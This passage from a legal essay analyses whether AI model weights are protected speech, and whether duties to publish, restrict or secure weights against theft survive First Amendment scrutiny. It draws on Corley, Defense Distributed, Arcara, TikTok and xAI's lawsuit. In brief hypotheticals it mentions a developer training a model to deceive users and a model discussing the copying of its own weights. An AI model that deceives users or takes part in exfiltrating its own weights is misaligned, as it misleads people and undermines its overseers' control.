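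The *Corley* court treated code differently depending on whether it communicated with a computer, a program's user or another programmer. A programmer's instructions to a computer are never protected. Communication with a user may be, depending on whether it conveys something to the user's mind, but a program's function does not become speech merely because a user clicks to start it. The First Amendment covers communication with another programmer, and the court saw no reason to treat object code differently from source code in that context. The challenged law still passed intermediate scrutiny because it applied to what the software could do to a DVD, not to the information it conveyed to a reader. *Corley* is therefore useful to a government that wants to limit the publication of weights, even if a court finds that weights are speech.

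### The gun-file case

Defense Distributed is a Texas company that publishes files for 3D-printing guns. One of its designs, the Liberator, is a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue the company for negligence and public nuisance unless it stopped publishing such files for residents of the state. The company took its files off the web and for some months mailed them to customers on USB drives.

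That November, New Jersey followed its threat of liability with a law making it a crime to give anyone in the state who is not a licensed gun manufacturer code that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or its parts. Defense Distributed put its files back online in 2020, with a screening system that excludes unlicensed people in New Jersey, and continued its lawsuit.

On February 12, 2026, a unanimous panel of the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, ruled against the company. Krause, writing for the court, agreed with the earlier decisions that the First Amendment can cover code. But she held that courts cannot assume it does, because code is inherently functional. Anyone claiming protection must show that the particular use of code the rule burdens expresses or communicates ideas. The First Amendment does not cover purely functional code, which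 has no expressive purpose, use or intent.

A court has to decide from the facts which kind it is dealing with. Krause listed five considerations: the code's technical nature, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what purpose it serves, and what, if anything, it communicates.

This is a clear break with *Junger*. Krause rejected the comparison between code and music because a score has no purely functional use, whereas code can do things that express nothing. She also rejected the idea that code is protected just because someone could learn from it. Using an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, she pointed out that robbing a bank is a very good way to show someone how it is done, but nobody has a First Amendment right to do it. She reasoned that if all code were speech, laws against distributing viruses and ransomware would be in doubt.

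Defense Distributed lost because its complaint left out necessary facts. It listed many types of file without explaining what they contained, how people used them, or which ones the New Jersey law covered. Some were plain text about federal gun laws, and the state had not restricted those files. The trial judge had explained what was missing and offered the company a chance to add it, but the company declined. The Third Circuit therefore did not decide whether files for printing guns are speech, or whether New Jersey's law was a prior restraint.

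The court rejected an argument that the law was too vague. The words "may be used to program" were clear enough because they applied to a narrow class of files with one specified function. A publication limit defined by training computation would be at least as clear. A limit on any model that "poses an unreasonable risk" would be harder to defend, because people who knew every fact about a model could still disagree about whether the words applied.

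Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that the ruling had improved software companies' chances of First Amendment protection, since the Third Circuit had now accepted that code can be speech. But a law-journal commentary, *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), called it "A New Test and a New Obstacle". Both assessments are fair, because the Third Circuit had never ruled on the question before and its acceptance of the principle helps companies there, but plaintiffs in the Sixth Circuit have an easier case to make.

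Two weeks later, a federal trial court in Florida found the test persuasive and applied it in *CTRLPew v. Chiu*, denying temporary relief because the complaint lacked the necessary facts, according to *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Blackman and Flores, 2026). Blackman and Flores represent Defense Distributed, and their petition asks the Supreme Court to take its case.

Blackman and Flores argue that the Third Circuit should have considered code's function only after treating the code as speech. They point out that courts treat incitement and threats as speech, even though both cause harm, and then ask when the government may punish them. They also claim that the Third Circuit alone departs from a consensus of the Second, Sixth and D.C. Circuits. The Third Circuit does conflict with the Sixth, whose reasoning Krause explicitly rejected, but Blackman and Flores overstate the wider consensus.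 The Second Circuit excluded some communication through code from First Amendment coverage altogether, and in the D.C. Circuit's case, *Green v. Department of Justice* (2022), the parties did not dispute coverage.

The Supreme Court has not decided whether to hear the case. It received the petition, No. 26-184, on August 10, 2026. According to the Court's docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), New Jersey first waived its right to respond, but the Court requested a response on September 24. The state filed its brief opposing review on November 25. The Court normally asks for a response before taking a case, so the request suggests that at least one justice was interested, but the Court still denies most petitions for which it requests a response.

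Even if the Court takes the case, it may not address code. The petition's other question is whether the lawsuit belongs in Texas, where Defense Distributed first filed it and where the Fifth Circuit has held that it should stay. If the Court ruled only on that question, it could send the case back to Texas, and the Third Circuit's test would probably not survive as precedent. If the Court declines the case, the disagreement between the circuits will remain.

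### Are weights speech?

Writers who have considered weights specifically are divided. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, Trevino and Nikolich, and Mark and Scher hold that weights are functional and that the First Amendment probably doesn't cover them. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, and an essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, take the other side, and the essay argues for strict scrutiny.

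The case against First Amendment coverage starts with the fact that no one writes a model's weights. Larkfield's engineers wrote the program that trained B, but the training produced the weights, and a person who opens the file can't read them as a statement about anything. In that respect weights are further from human language than object code, which is at least compiled from source code that a programmer wrote.

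This is a serious problem for Larkfield under the Third Circuit's rule, because the code's technical nature and what it communicates both count. It is a problem even in the Sixth Circuit, where *Junger* covers source code because programmers write it for one another to read. B's training program easily fits that description, but the weights don't, so a court would have to extend *Junger* to cover them.

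Larkfield could reply that specialists do learn from weights, since researchers search them for the internal patterns behind a model's behaviour. The comparison with a musical score suggests that it doesn't matter if most people can't read them. But a geologist also learns from a rock, and that doesn't make the rock a message. Under the Third Circuit's rule, Larkfield would have to show more than that weights can teach somebody something.

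The code-as-speech argument works better for someone who publishes weights as part of an exchange of ideas. Suppose a university laboratory claims that a new training method makes models more honest, and posts a model's weights so that others can check the claim. The weights then serve much the same purpose as Bernstein's code did for cryptographers. The laboratory could give a court facts under each of the Third Circuit's five headings, including who will use the weights and what they expect to learn. Larkfield could say the same of any researchers who use B, but most people who download B will want it to write their emails or fix their software.

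Another argument for coverage is that weights do nothing until somebody runs them. Defense Distributed made the same argument about its gun files, which Blackman and Flores describe as "mere information stores" that do not run on their own. The Third Circuit found the argument insufficient. The Second Circuit's reasoning in *Corley* does not help Larkfield either, because loading B onto a rented computer takes more effort than clicking an icon but requires no more understanding of the weights. Larkfield would not need the argument in the Sixth Circuit, where code can be covered even though it does something.

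Calling weights "information" does little to help Larkfield. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a case about the sale of data on doctors' prescriptions, the Supreme Court said that creating and spreading information is speech, but Krause read that as a passing comment. She thought code was closer to aeronautical charts. Courts have treated those charts as products, even though they are full of information, because pilots rely on them as they rely on a compass. People who run a model rely on its weights in much the same way. The *Junger* court did refer to exchanging information, but it meant information about programming, and weights contain little that would help a programmer write a better program.

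The best argument for coverage is that language models produce sentences, whereas a printed gun or an unlocked DVD is not speech by the person who wrote the file. A model's developer also makes choices about those sentences, such as how blunt the model should be or how it should handle a question about abortion. Blackman and Flores cite Justice Amy Coney Barrett's observation, in a 2024 case about social media, that an algorithm may just carry out people's expressive choices. If Larkfield trained B to argue in a particular way, a ban on B would suppress the result of such choices.

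The Third Circuit's test allows for this, because under it courts consider whether code serves to express an idea, to perform a function, or both. Larkfield would have to describe the choices it made and show that users encounter them. *Junger* is less relevant because it is about code as a message to other programmers. Under *Corley*, what reaches a program's user may be protected, but is not always.

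The weakness in this argument is that Larkfield does not know what B will write. A user chooses the subject, and someone with the weights can train the developer's choices out of the model in an afternoon. A court might therefore accept that B's answers are speech, perhaps the user's, and still treat the weights as the tool that made them. The First Amendment would still limit the government, because banning a tool for producing speech, such as the printing press, also burdens speech. But a safety limit on a few of the most capable models is much less like such a ban, because many other models would still be available.

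### Which level of scrutiny

A limit on publishing weights could receive only intermediate scrutiny even if the First Amendment covers weights. In *Junger* and *Corley*, the courts held that code was speech but chose intermediate scrutiny because the rules regulated what the code did. To get strict scrutiny, Larkfield would have to show that a publication limit depends on what a model communicates.

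That may depend on the danger Congress has in mind. A ban on releasing models that can break into computer networks unaided resembles the rule in *Corley*, because the harm happens without anyone reading the model's output. If Congress instead bars models that can produce instructions for making a dangerous virus, the harm comes from a person reading and following those instructions, and the government is objecting to the content of the output.

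The Supreme Court's decision for the Colorado counsellor makes limits on publishing weights more vulnerable, because the Court looked past the state's label and found that the state objected to what she said. A challenger would argue that testing whether a model gives good answers about viruses is testing content. The government would answer that the rule restricts a file of numbers, and that the person posting it isn't saying anything about viruses.

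The aeronautical-chart case that Krause relied on could help either side. The Ninth Circuit compared charts to a compass and contrasted them with a book about mushrooms, which it regarded as pure thought and expression. A chatbot's explanation of which mushrooms are poisonous closely resembles the book, though the model's weights look more like the chart or compass. A court's answer would probably depend on whether it thought the law restricted the explanation or the tool that produced it.

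The law might survive strict scrutiny. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court applied a demanding test to a ban on giving expert advice to foreign terrorist groups and upheld it, partly because it deferred to the government's judgment on national security. That ban still let people speak freely about the groups as long as they didn't work with them. A ban on posting weights would affect everyone who wanted the model, most of whom have no connection with terrorism, and would be harder to justify as the least restrictive means.

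Where a developer sues could therefore change the result. In the Sixth Circuit, Larkfield would argue for a modest extension of *Junger* and, if it succeeded, would probably face intermediate scrutiny. In the Third Circuit, it would first have to plead detailed facts about B and its users, which Defense Distributed failed to do. It could do so by attaching its technical reports and statements from researchers. But a test that depends so heavily on particular uses makes it hard to strike down a law on its face, since posting weights may be expressive for a university and not for a company. California has no binding appellate ruling on whether code is speech, so both sides would argue from other circuits' decisions.

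If a court applied intermediate scrutiny, the design of the limit would matter a good deal. A fixed ninety-day wait, with published tests and a right to release the weights if the agency misses its deadline, burdens far less speech than a licence the agency can withhold indefinitely. The government would still have to prove that the danger was real and that the tests could detect it.

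## Whether the code-as-speech cases reach a duty to prevent theft

Bernstein, Junger, Corley and Defense Distributed each wanted to share files, and each ended up in court because someone used the law to stop them. A weight-security duty doesn't stop anyone who wants to publish. Larkfield doesn't want to post model A's weights, and the duty exists to stop thieves. This difference probably takes the duty outside the code-as-speech cases even if weights are speech, though no court has ruled on the point.

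### A rule with no willing publisher

A final victory would have let Bernstein post his encryption code without a licence. If Larkfield defeated a security duty, it could leave A's weights on an unencrypted server, but it would be no freer to publish them, because the duty already let it publish whenever it liked. Silva (2026), in *Expressive Software Development*, observes that the "code is speech" argument has mostly been used in cases about bans on sharing source code. A security duty contains no such ban, as long as the developer's own permission is enough to authorise a transfer.

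Larkfield would also have trouble identifying an audience. When it moves A's weights from storage to the machines that run the model, it communicates only with computers, and the *Corley* court held that such communication is never protected. A thief who copies the weights may learn from them, but Larkfield has told the thief nothing, just as a diarist tells nothing to a burglar who reads the diary. Part of the Third Circuit's test is who is communicating with whom, and here Larkfield is not communicating with anyone. The legal scholar Robert Post made a similar argument in 2000. In Silva's summary, code that its owner neither shares nor discusses is not part of public debate, so the First Amendment does not cover it.

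The First Amendment protects a right to receive speech, but that right does not help people who want A's weights. In a 1976 case about advertising prescription drug prices, the Supreme Court explained that freedom of speech presupposes a willing speaker. If Larkfield does not want to share A, a researcher who wants to study it has no willing speaker.

A court can uphold a duty to secure weights without deciding that weights are merely tools. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) describes weights as functional and also as valuable assets open to theft, and a security duty depends only on their being valuable and open to theft. Similarly, films are protected speech, but fire codes required studios to keep early films in fire-resistant vaults because they were printed on nitrate stock, which burns fiercely. The codes governed storage, and studios could still show their films to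 anyone they liked.

The comparison is imperfect because nitrate film burns whatever it depicts, while A's weights are dangerous because of what the model can do. The model may be able to explain how to make a virus, so the law might depend partly on content. This matters less for a security duty than for a publication limit, because Larkfield's hosted model could still give any explanation that the law otherwise allowed. Congress could also avoid the issue by basing the threshold on the amount of computation used in training.

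### Rules about conduct that affect speakers

The closest Supreme Court authority is *Arcara v. Cloud Books, Inc.* (1986), which concerned an adult bookshop in New York. A deputy sheriff had watched customers have sex on the premises and solicit for prostitution, with the management's knowledge. State law called for any building used this way to be closed for a year. New York's highest court refused to allow the closure, reasoning that an order against the sexual activity would have stopped it without also stopping the sale of books.

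The Supreme Court reversed, six to three, and held that the First Amendment did not apply. Almost any legal penalty has some effect on speech, since a person who pays damages has less money left for political advertisements. The Court therefore limited First Amendment scrutiny of such penalties to cases where conduct with a significant expressive element drew the penalty, or where the law inevitably singles out people engaged in expression. It added that a bookseller who knowingly let fire-code violations continue could not use the First Amendment to keep the shop open.

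Failing to encrypt a file looks much more like a fire-code violation than a protest, so the first situation does not describe Larkfield. The second might, and it raises the most serious objection to the argument. A challenger would also stress that the prostitution in *Arcara* had nothing to do with the books, whereas a security duty concerns the very files that may be speech.

A case about information itself is therefore a harder test of the argument. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that barred pharmacies from selling records of what each doctor prescribed, or letting anyone use them for marketing, unless the doctor agreed. Vermont argued that the law only regulated access to information. The Court replied that the records were in private hands and that pharmacies faced punishment for passing them on.

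Vermont's law differed from a security duty in two ways, although that reasoning seems at first to threaten any rule about who may have a file. The pharmacies wanted to sell the records and companies that collect such data wanted to buy them, whereas a security duty denies weights only to people the developer has not authorised. Vermont also let researchers, insurers and journalists use records that it denied to drug companies' sales staff, because it thought the sales talk too persuasive. A security duty excludes unauthorised people regardless of their opinions.

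The Supreme Court also remarked that a statute allowing disclosure only in a few narrow circumstances, as federal medical-privacy law does, would present "quite a different case", though it did not decide whether such a statute would be valid. A security duty that leaves the holder free to disclose is even further from Vermont's law, because a privacy statute at least restrains a hospital that wants to sell its records. *Sorrell* would help Larkfield much more if Larkfield needed the government's permission for a transfer it wanted to make.

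### Breaking digital locks

Laws against breaking digital locks come closer to the problem than *Arcara* does, because what the lock protects is often plainly speech. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking the locks on copyrighted works. It also forbids trafficking in lock-breaking tools, the rule at issue in *Corley*. In *Green v. United States Department of Justice* (2024), the plaintiffs asked the D.C. Circuit to strike down both rules entirely. They included Matthew Green, who studies computer security at Johns Hopkins University, and Andrew Huang, who wanted to sell a device for capturing and editing protected video streams.

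The plaintiffs argued that many people break digital locks in order to speak, such as a filmmaker who needs a clip for a documentary. The D.C. Circuit nevertheless classed lock-breaking as conduct, like trespass. Protesters sometimes trespass to make a point, but the law against trespass applies equally to birdwatchers and drug dealers. The court also considered selling a tool for breaking digital locks no more expressive than selling lock picks to someone who wants to break into a bookshop.

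The D.C. Circuit also rejected a general right to access and learn from digital works. The right to read does not entitle people to everything they would like to read, just as a theatre critic who wants a photograph for a review must still obey the theatre's ban on cameras. The court added that opening works against their owners' wishes would undermine the owners' control over their own speech, including their right not to speak. Larkfield exercises something like that right when it keeps A private, and a theft would override its choice.

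*Green* therefore defeats any claim by the thief, even if A's weights are as expressive as a film. It supports the government less directly against Larkfield, because the copyright act protects locks that owners choose to install, while a security duty requires the owner to install one and pay for it. *Corley* has the same limit, since the Second Circuit had no reason to consider a rule requiring locks.

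The act itself might not protect A. It covers locks on copyrighted works, but copyright normally requires a human author, and weights may not have one because a training process produces them. Prosecutors would more likely rely on laws against computer intrusion and trade secret theft.

### The TikTok decision

In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court came close to deciding how far the First Amendment reaches security rules. Congress had made it illegal to distribute or maintain the video app in the United States unless its Chinese parent company gave up control. The law was about ownership, but in practice it banned an app with more than 170 million American users.

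The Supreme Court admitted that it had never set out a clear framework for rules about non-expressive activity that fall heavily on people engaged in expression. Instead of setting one out, it assumed that the First Amendment applied and upheld the law anyway. But Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that precedent "leaves no doubt" that it applied, according to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney.

The Court did name some features that might take a law outside First Amendment scrutiny, including the law's focus on a foreign adversary and the number of causal steps between what the law regulated and the burden on speech. Both could help a weight-security duty avoid that scrutiny, though the first would help only to the extent that the duty targeted foreign spies. For Larkfield, the causal chain is long. The duty raises its costs, higher costs might lead it to train a smaller model or none, and only then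 would the public hear less from its models.

The decision also suggests how a court would treat the duty if it did apply the First Amendment. The Supreme Court used intermediate scrutiny because the government wanted to keep China from collecting Americans' personal data, a purpose unrelated to what anyone said on TikTok. Keeping a foreign government from obtaining model weights is a very similar purpose. The duty would also burden speech far less than closing an app used by half the country.

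The Court stressed that its holding was narrow and that a law aimed at any other speaker would need its own analysis. Still, a judge who found it hard to decide whether the First Amendment covers the duty to prevent theft could follow the Court's example by assuming that it does and applying intermediate scrutiny. That would leave the no-willing-publisher argument unresolved, but the duty would probably survive.

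### Duties to protect customer data

American companies already have legal duties to protect valuable files from theft. The Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) Safeguards Rule, for example, covers financial businesses other than banks, such as mortgage brokers and car dealers that arrange loans. It requires most of them to encrypt customer information, control who can access it, protect access with more than a password, and test their defences. A security duty for model weights could impose almost the same requirements.

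The FTC also brings cases under its general power to stop unfair business practices. In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp.* (2015), hackers broke into a hotel company's systems three times and took payment-card details from more than 600,000 customers. Wyndham argued that the FTC had no authority over data security and had not given fair notice of what the law required. The Third Circuit, which later decided the gun-file case, rejected both arguments. Wyndham did not argue that the First Amendment protected its way of storing card numbers.

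No reported decision appears to have treated a duty to secure data as a restriction on speech, even though customer records are information and companies have used *Sorrell* to challenge privacy laws that restrict what they may collect or sell. The most likely explanation is that a duty to secure records doesn't stop a company from saying anything it wants to say. Still, the lack of challenges is weaker evidence than a ruling would be. Customer data also differs from weights because its theft directly harms the people it describes.

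Companies that have beaten data-security orders have won on grounds other than the First Amendment. In 2018 the Eleventh Circuit threw out an FTC order requiring LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory, to have a "reasonably designed" security programme, because the order did not say clearly enough what the company had to do. If a statute required an AI developer only to keep its weights "secure", the developer would have a better chance with that argument than with the First Amendment.

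### A rule for a few expressive companies

The objection best supported by precedent relies on the second situation in *Arcara*, a law that singles out people engaged in expression. That situation comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983). Minnesota had exempted newspapers from its sales tax but taxed the paper and ink they used. It also exempted each publication's first $100,000 of paper and ink a year, so only 11 publishers owed any tax in 1974, and the *Star Tribune*'s owner paid about two-thirds of the total.

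The Supreme Court struck down Minnesota's tax on ink even though ink is not speech and nothing showed that the state wanted to censor anyone. A legislature that can tax a few newspapers alone can use the tax to threaten them, without facing the opposition that a tax on every business would provoke. The state therefore needed a compelling reason to treat the press differently, and the need for revenue was not enough because the state could have taxed businesses generally.

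A weight-security duty could look rather similar. California's $500 million revenue threshold limits framework duties to a small group of companies, whose best-known products generate prose. Larkfield could argue that Congress had imposed a special cost on a new medium's equivalent of paper and ink.

The reply is that Minnesota had no reason to tax ink that did not apply equally to steel, whereas weights have unusual features that matter for preventing theft. A thief can copy them onto one drive and then use them to attack others. In *TikTok*, the Supreme Court accepted that a special characteristic of the company could justify treating it differently. It had also held in *Leathers v. Medlock* (1991) that taxing cable television differently from other media does not by itself raise First Amendment concerns. *Leathers* supports the reply only weakly, because the Court relied on the breadth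 of the Arkansas tax, which covered many kinds of goods and services.

A duty drafted to cover everyone who holds weights above a given level of danger, including models that design proteins or search for software flaws, would depend on risk rather than on whether a company produces language. A revenue threshold is harder to defend, because a start-up's weights are just as dangerous if stolen. Such a threshold resembles Minnesota's exemption for small newspapers, though sparing small companies an expense they cannot afford is at least a neutral reason for it.

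### If making a model is itself expression

The no-willing-publisher argument depends on the assumption that speech begins when a developer shares something. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, hopes that courts will accept a broader theory. The blogger Zvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, quotes him asking which facts would best show that "creation, distribution, and use of frontier AI is a form of protected expression". Ball wants an argument that goes further than the claim that code is speech, and points out that the technology is a large *language* model. If he is right, Larkfield was engaged in expression when it trained A, even if it never published the weights.

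That would weaken the argument but probably would not defeat the duty. Making a film is also protected, but a film studio still has to follow electrical codes and wage laws. In *Green*, the D.C. Circuit considered the claim that lock-breaking, like filming, is sometimes a step in creating speech. The court answered that even if this were true, it would only begin the First Amendment inquiry, and the government could still win under intermediate scrutiny.

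Ball's policy views also fit a security duty fairly well. He prefers to regulate the leading laboratories as organisations rather than regulate the models, partly because he expects the First Amendment to limit detailed rules about how models behave. A rule about who at Larkfield may copy a file regulates the organisation. Zvi doubts that Ball's theory will succeed, but predicts that if courts did stop the government from controlling how people use models, the government would try to control who can train or obtain them. Rules on storing weights would then become more attractive to the government.

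Silva makes a different argument for the same objection. Programmers today build most software from code that other people wrote, and recent Supreme Court decisions protect the editorial choices of people who compile others' work. A law requiring developers to include government-approved code might therefore compel them to make an editorial choice they reject. For example, a security duty could require Larkfield to use an approved encryption program.

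This argument is stronger for features that users encounter than for the security measures on a company's servers. No one takes Larkfield's choice of encryption program as part of A's message. Accepting the argument would also put the Safeguards Rule and many other ordinary security requirements in doubt, and Silva acknowledges that results like this may force the Supreme Court to reconsider how broadly it defines speech. The argument would be stronger if the duty governed what the model says, for instance by requiring Larkfield to train A never to discuss copying its own weights.

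### Security standards as a punishment

Officials can also use a valid rule to punish a critic. Suppose Larkfield's chief executive criticises the president. A month later, inspectors find minor faults at Larkfield that they have overlooked at three competitors, and they order the company to shut down its servers until it fixes them.

The courts deciding these cases recognised that officials could use a general law to suppress speech. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books, Inc.*, the Supreme Court noted that the bookshop might have had a claim of selective prosecution if it could show that officials wanted to suppress its books. Justice O'Connor agreed that arresting a newsreader for a traffic offence raises no First Amendment question, but said the case would be different if a city used a nuisance law as a pretext for closing a bookshop. The D.C. Circuit reasoned similarly in *Green* that if a city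 refused a building permit to an unpopular newspaper, the newspaper's remedy would be to challenge that refusal, and the permit law itself would stand.

So the First Amendment would protect Larkfield from the punishment without making the security duty invalid, but that protection may be hard to use. LabMD's owner, Michael Daugherty, claimed that FTC lawyers had pursued his company because he publicly criticised the agency. He sued them personally, and in 2018 the D.C. Circuit held that they were immune from the suit. A company whose security is faulty will find it especially hard to prove that officials acted because of its opinions.

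The risk has probably grown. In mid-2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the president may dismiss the heads of regulatory agencies at will, except at the Federal Reserve. Zvi notes that this makes it much harder to create an AI regulator free of political influence. He also observed that summer that Anthropic needed approval from the NSA and the Pentagon to bring back Fable 5, and that the company's relations with the Pentagon were poor. Congress could reduce the risk by writing specific standards, using outside auditors and giving companies a quick appeal. A duty to be "adequately secure", enforced by an official the president can dismiss at will, would leave much more room for abuse.

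### Two duties under the *O'Brien* test

A rule can also prevent speech by making it unaffordable. In Larkfield's best case, weights are fully protected speech and the cost of securing them is enough to bring the First Amendment into play. A court would then probably apply the test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who burned his draft card in protest at the Vietnam War.

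The Supreme Court restated the test in *Arcara*. The rule must be within the government's constitutional power and must further an important or substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression. Its incidental restriction on speech must be no greater than is essential to that interest. Later decisions, including *TikTok*, relax this last requirement to the usual standard for intermediate scrutiny, which does not require the least restrictive rule.

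Suppose first that federal law requires Larkfield to protect A's weights at about SL3, the level on the research organisation RAND's scale that should stop organised criminals and insiders, and that complying costs $10 million a year, or 2 percent of its $500 million revenue.

Congress has the power to impose this duty under its authority over interstate commerce, because Larkfield sells access to A across the country. The interest in keeping a dangerous model from criminals is plainly important. The government would need evidence that thieves want such weights and could do harm with them, but in *TikTok* the Supreme Court gave substantial respect to Congress's predictions about national security, even though no one had shown that China had taken the data.

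Larkfield's best chance is at the third step. It could point out that the duty leaves it free to publish A's weights, and question whether the government is serious about the danger. In *TikTok*, the Supreme Court answered a similar complaint by saying that the government need not deal with every part of a problem at once. Publication also differs from theft because Larkfield can test A and decide that releasing it would do more good than harm, whereas a thief will not make that judgment and may keep the model for attacks that nobody else can prepare for. A rule that leaves the owner free to publish is also hardly an attempt to suppress expression.

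At the fourth step, the duty removes no model from the market and forbids no output. Larkfield loses some money, and its researchers lose some time waiting for access. Prosecuting thieves instead would burden Larkfield less, but many of them are abroad, and prosecution would not recover the weights. The SL3-type duty should therefore pass. Earlier cases support this conclusion. The legal scholar Kyle Langvardt, whom Silva quotes, found in 2023 that the government had never lost a code case under intermediate scrutiny.

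Suppose that Congress requires protection against the most capable foreign intelligence services, and only three companies in the country can afford it. Larkfield has to delete A and stop training models of that size. Congress has the same power as before, and the interest is if anything more important, because the attackers are more dangerous. At the third step, a court would look harder for a hidden purpose. If those three companies had lobbied for the standard, or if legislators had said they wanted fewer AI companies with the wrong politics, the duty would look much less neutral.

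The fourth step becomes the main difficulty. If weights are speech, the law now prevents most developers from producing a whole class of speech. The bookseller in *Arcara* could reopen elsewhere, and TikTok could have continued under a new owner, but Larkfield has no comparable alternative unless it can store its weights with one of the three. The government would have to show that the expensive measures stop many thefts that SL3 would not. It would also have to explain why companies could not share secure facilities or be given several years to comply.

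The duty's scope could decide the case. If the duty covered only the few models that would give a hostile state a serious new weapon, Larkfield could still make and sell all its other models, and a court might accept the burden. If it covered every large model, including those no more capable than ones anyone can already download, it would protect many models not worth stealing and would probably fail. A challenger would also invoke *Minneapolis Star*, although the Minnesota tax in that case fell only on the largest publishers, and this duty would put all but the largest developers out of business.

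*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) places measures against exfiltration in a scheme that would also require government approval to train a model, release its weights or offer access to it. It compares these measures to the safety features of a nuclear reactor. Joining the two kinds of rule this way would give up much of the security duty's legal advantage, because Larkfield could then argue that the expensive security standard is a condition on a licence to speak.

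### Stolen weights in innocent hands

Suppose a thief copies A's weights and sends them to a website whose owner had no part in the theft, and the owner posts them. The owner is a willing publisher, so any order to take the weights down raises all the questions about code and speech that a security duty avoids.

The owner would rely on the Supreme Court's decision in *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001). An unknown person had illegally recorded a telephone call between two officials of a teachers' union during a pay dispute, and a radio host broadcast the tape. The Court held that the host could not be punished, because someone else's crime did not remove protection from speech about a matter of public concern. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, Justice John Paul Stevens accepted that the law may on "rare occasions" suppress one person's speech to deter another's crime,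 but he did not consider this case one of them.

The holding is narrower than it sounds. Justice Stephen Breyer, who joined the majority, stressed that the broadcasters had acted lawfully until they aired the tape and that the call included a threat of physical harm. The majority expressly left open whether the rule would protect disclosing trade secrets.

A's weights would often be a trade secret, and the public probably does not need all of them to discuss A. If the stolen files showed that Larkfield had trained A to deceive its users, a newspaper could report this and publish its test results without posting a working copy of A. *Bartnicki* would strongly protect the report, but it would protect posting the working copy much less clearly.

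The facts of *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003) are closer to the theft of model weights. Andrew Bunner had posted the same DVD-decryption program as Corley, and the DVD industry sued him under California's trade-secret law. The California Supreme Court accepted that the program was speech but held that a court could order him to take it down if it contained trade secrets and he knew or should have known that someone had obtained them improperly. The court treated such an order as content-neutral because it protected property regardless of any message. It distinguished *Bartnicki* because the technical secrets in the program added little to public debate.

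Bunner eventually won because a lower court, to which the case had returned, found in 2004 that so many people had already posted the program that it was probably no longer secret. An order against him therefore restricted his speech without protecting anything. Stolen weights could spread as widely within days, and a court would then have no secret to protect and no practical way to remove the copies. The government's legal position is strongest before the theft, when it can require Larkfield to secure the weights and nobody with a right to publish them objects.

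## Security rules that also touch speech

A statute that requires Larkfield to guard its weights may also require it to publish a description of its defences, report a break-in, pass an audit before releasing a model, or bind its staff to secrecy. Any of these added requirements can burden speech even if the duty to guard the weights does not, and the size of the burden often depends on a few words in the statute.

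### Publishing a security framework

The First Amendment restricts laws that make people speak as well as laws that silence them. A law that dictates what a company tells the public is content-based, so courts normally start from strict scrutiny. For commercial speech, such as advertising, they apply the less demanding *Central Hudson* test, a form of intermediate scrutiny. The government must have a substantial interest, and the rule must directly advance that interest without going further than necessary.

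*Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) set an easier test. A lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no fee, and the Supreme Court let Ohio require him to mention that they might still owe court costs. Under this test, a state can require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement serves a reasonable purpose and is not unduly burdensome.

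The Supreme Court gave the word "uncontroversial" more force in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required pregnancy centres that opposed abortion to post a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because abortion is controversial. Later courts have disagreed about how far this reasoning extends. Sokhansanj and Arnold note in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (2026) that the Ninth Circuit upheld a warning about radiation from phones carried in a pocket, but that courts have struck down cancer warnings for two chemicals because scientists disagree about the risk.

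A law can also fail because the speech it compels isn't commercial. California required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined hate speech, disinformation and other disputed kinds of content. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and found that this requirement would probably fail. The state's point that companies already put such views in their policies did not save the law. Writing a belief into a policy does not make it commercial speech, according to a passage quoted in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* on Eric Goldman's blog.

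### xAI's lawsuit

The leading test of how these rules apply to AI developers is a lawsuit that Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, filed against California in December 2025. It challenges Assembly Bill 2013, which requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a summary of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including where the data came from and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information.

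On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He reasoned that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models. Someone who wants medical answers, for instance, might check whether a model was trained on medical data. Bernal was inclined to regard the required information as factual and uncontroversial, but he applied *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. In the order, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes at length, he wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing", but not a likelihood.

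xAI appealed, and on November 18, 2026, it asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse. The court had published no decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The law remains in force in the meantime.

The appeal could affect security frameworks because xAI wants a broad ruling. It asks the court to limit *Zauderer* to disclosures that prevent deceptive advertising or, failing that, to speech that proposes a sale. LawAI, a legal research institute, warns that this would call SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act into question, along with many financial, environmental and safety disclosures. California wants a test close to rational basis. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, also urged a relaxed standard for factual transparency laws in a brief described on its page *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).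 Opponents of the suit quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* expect xAI to lose but think a broad win would do great damage.

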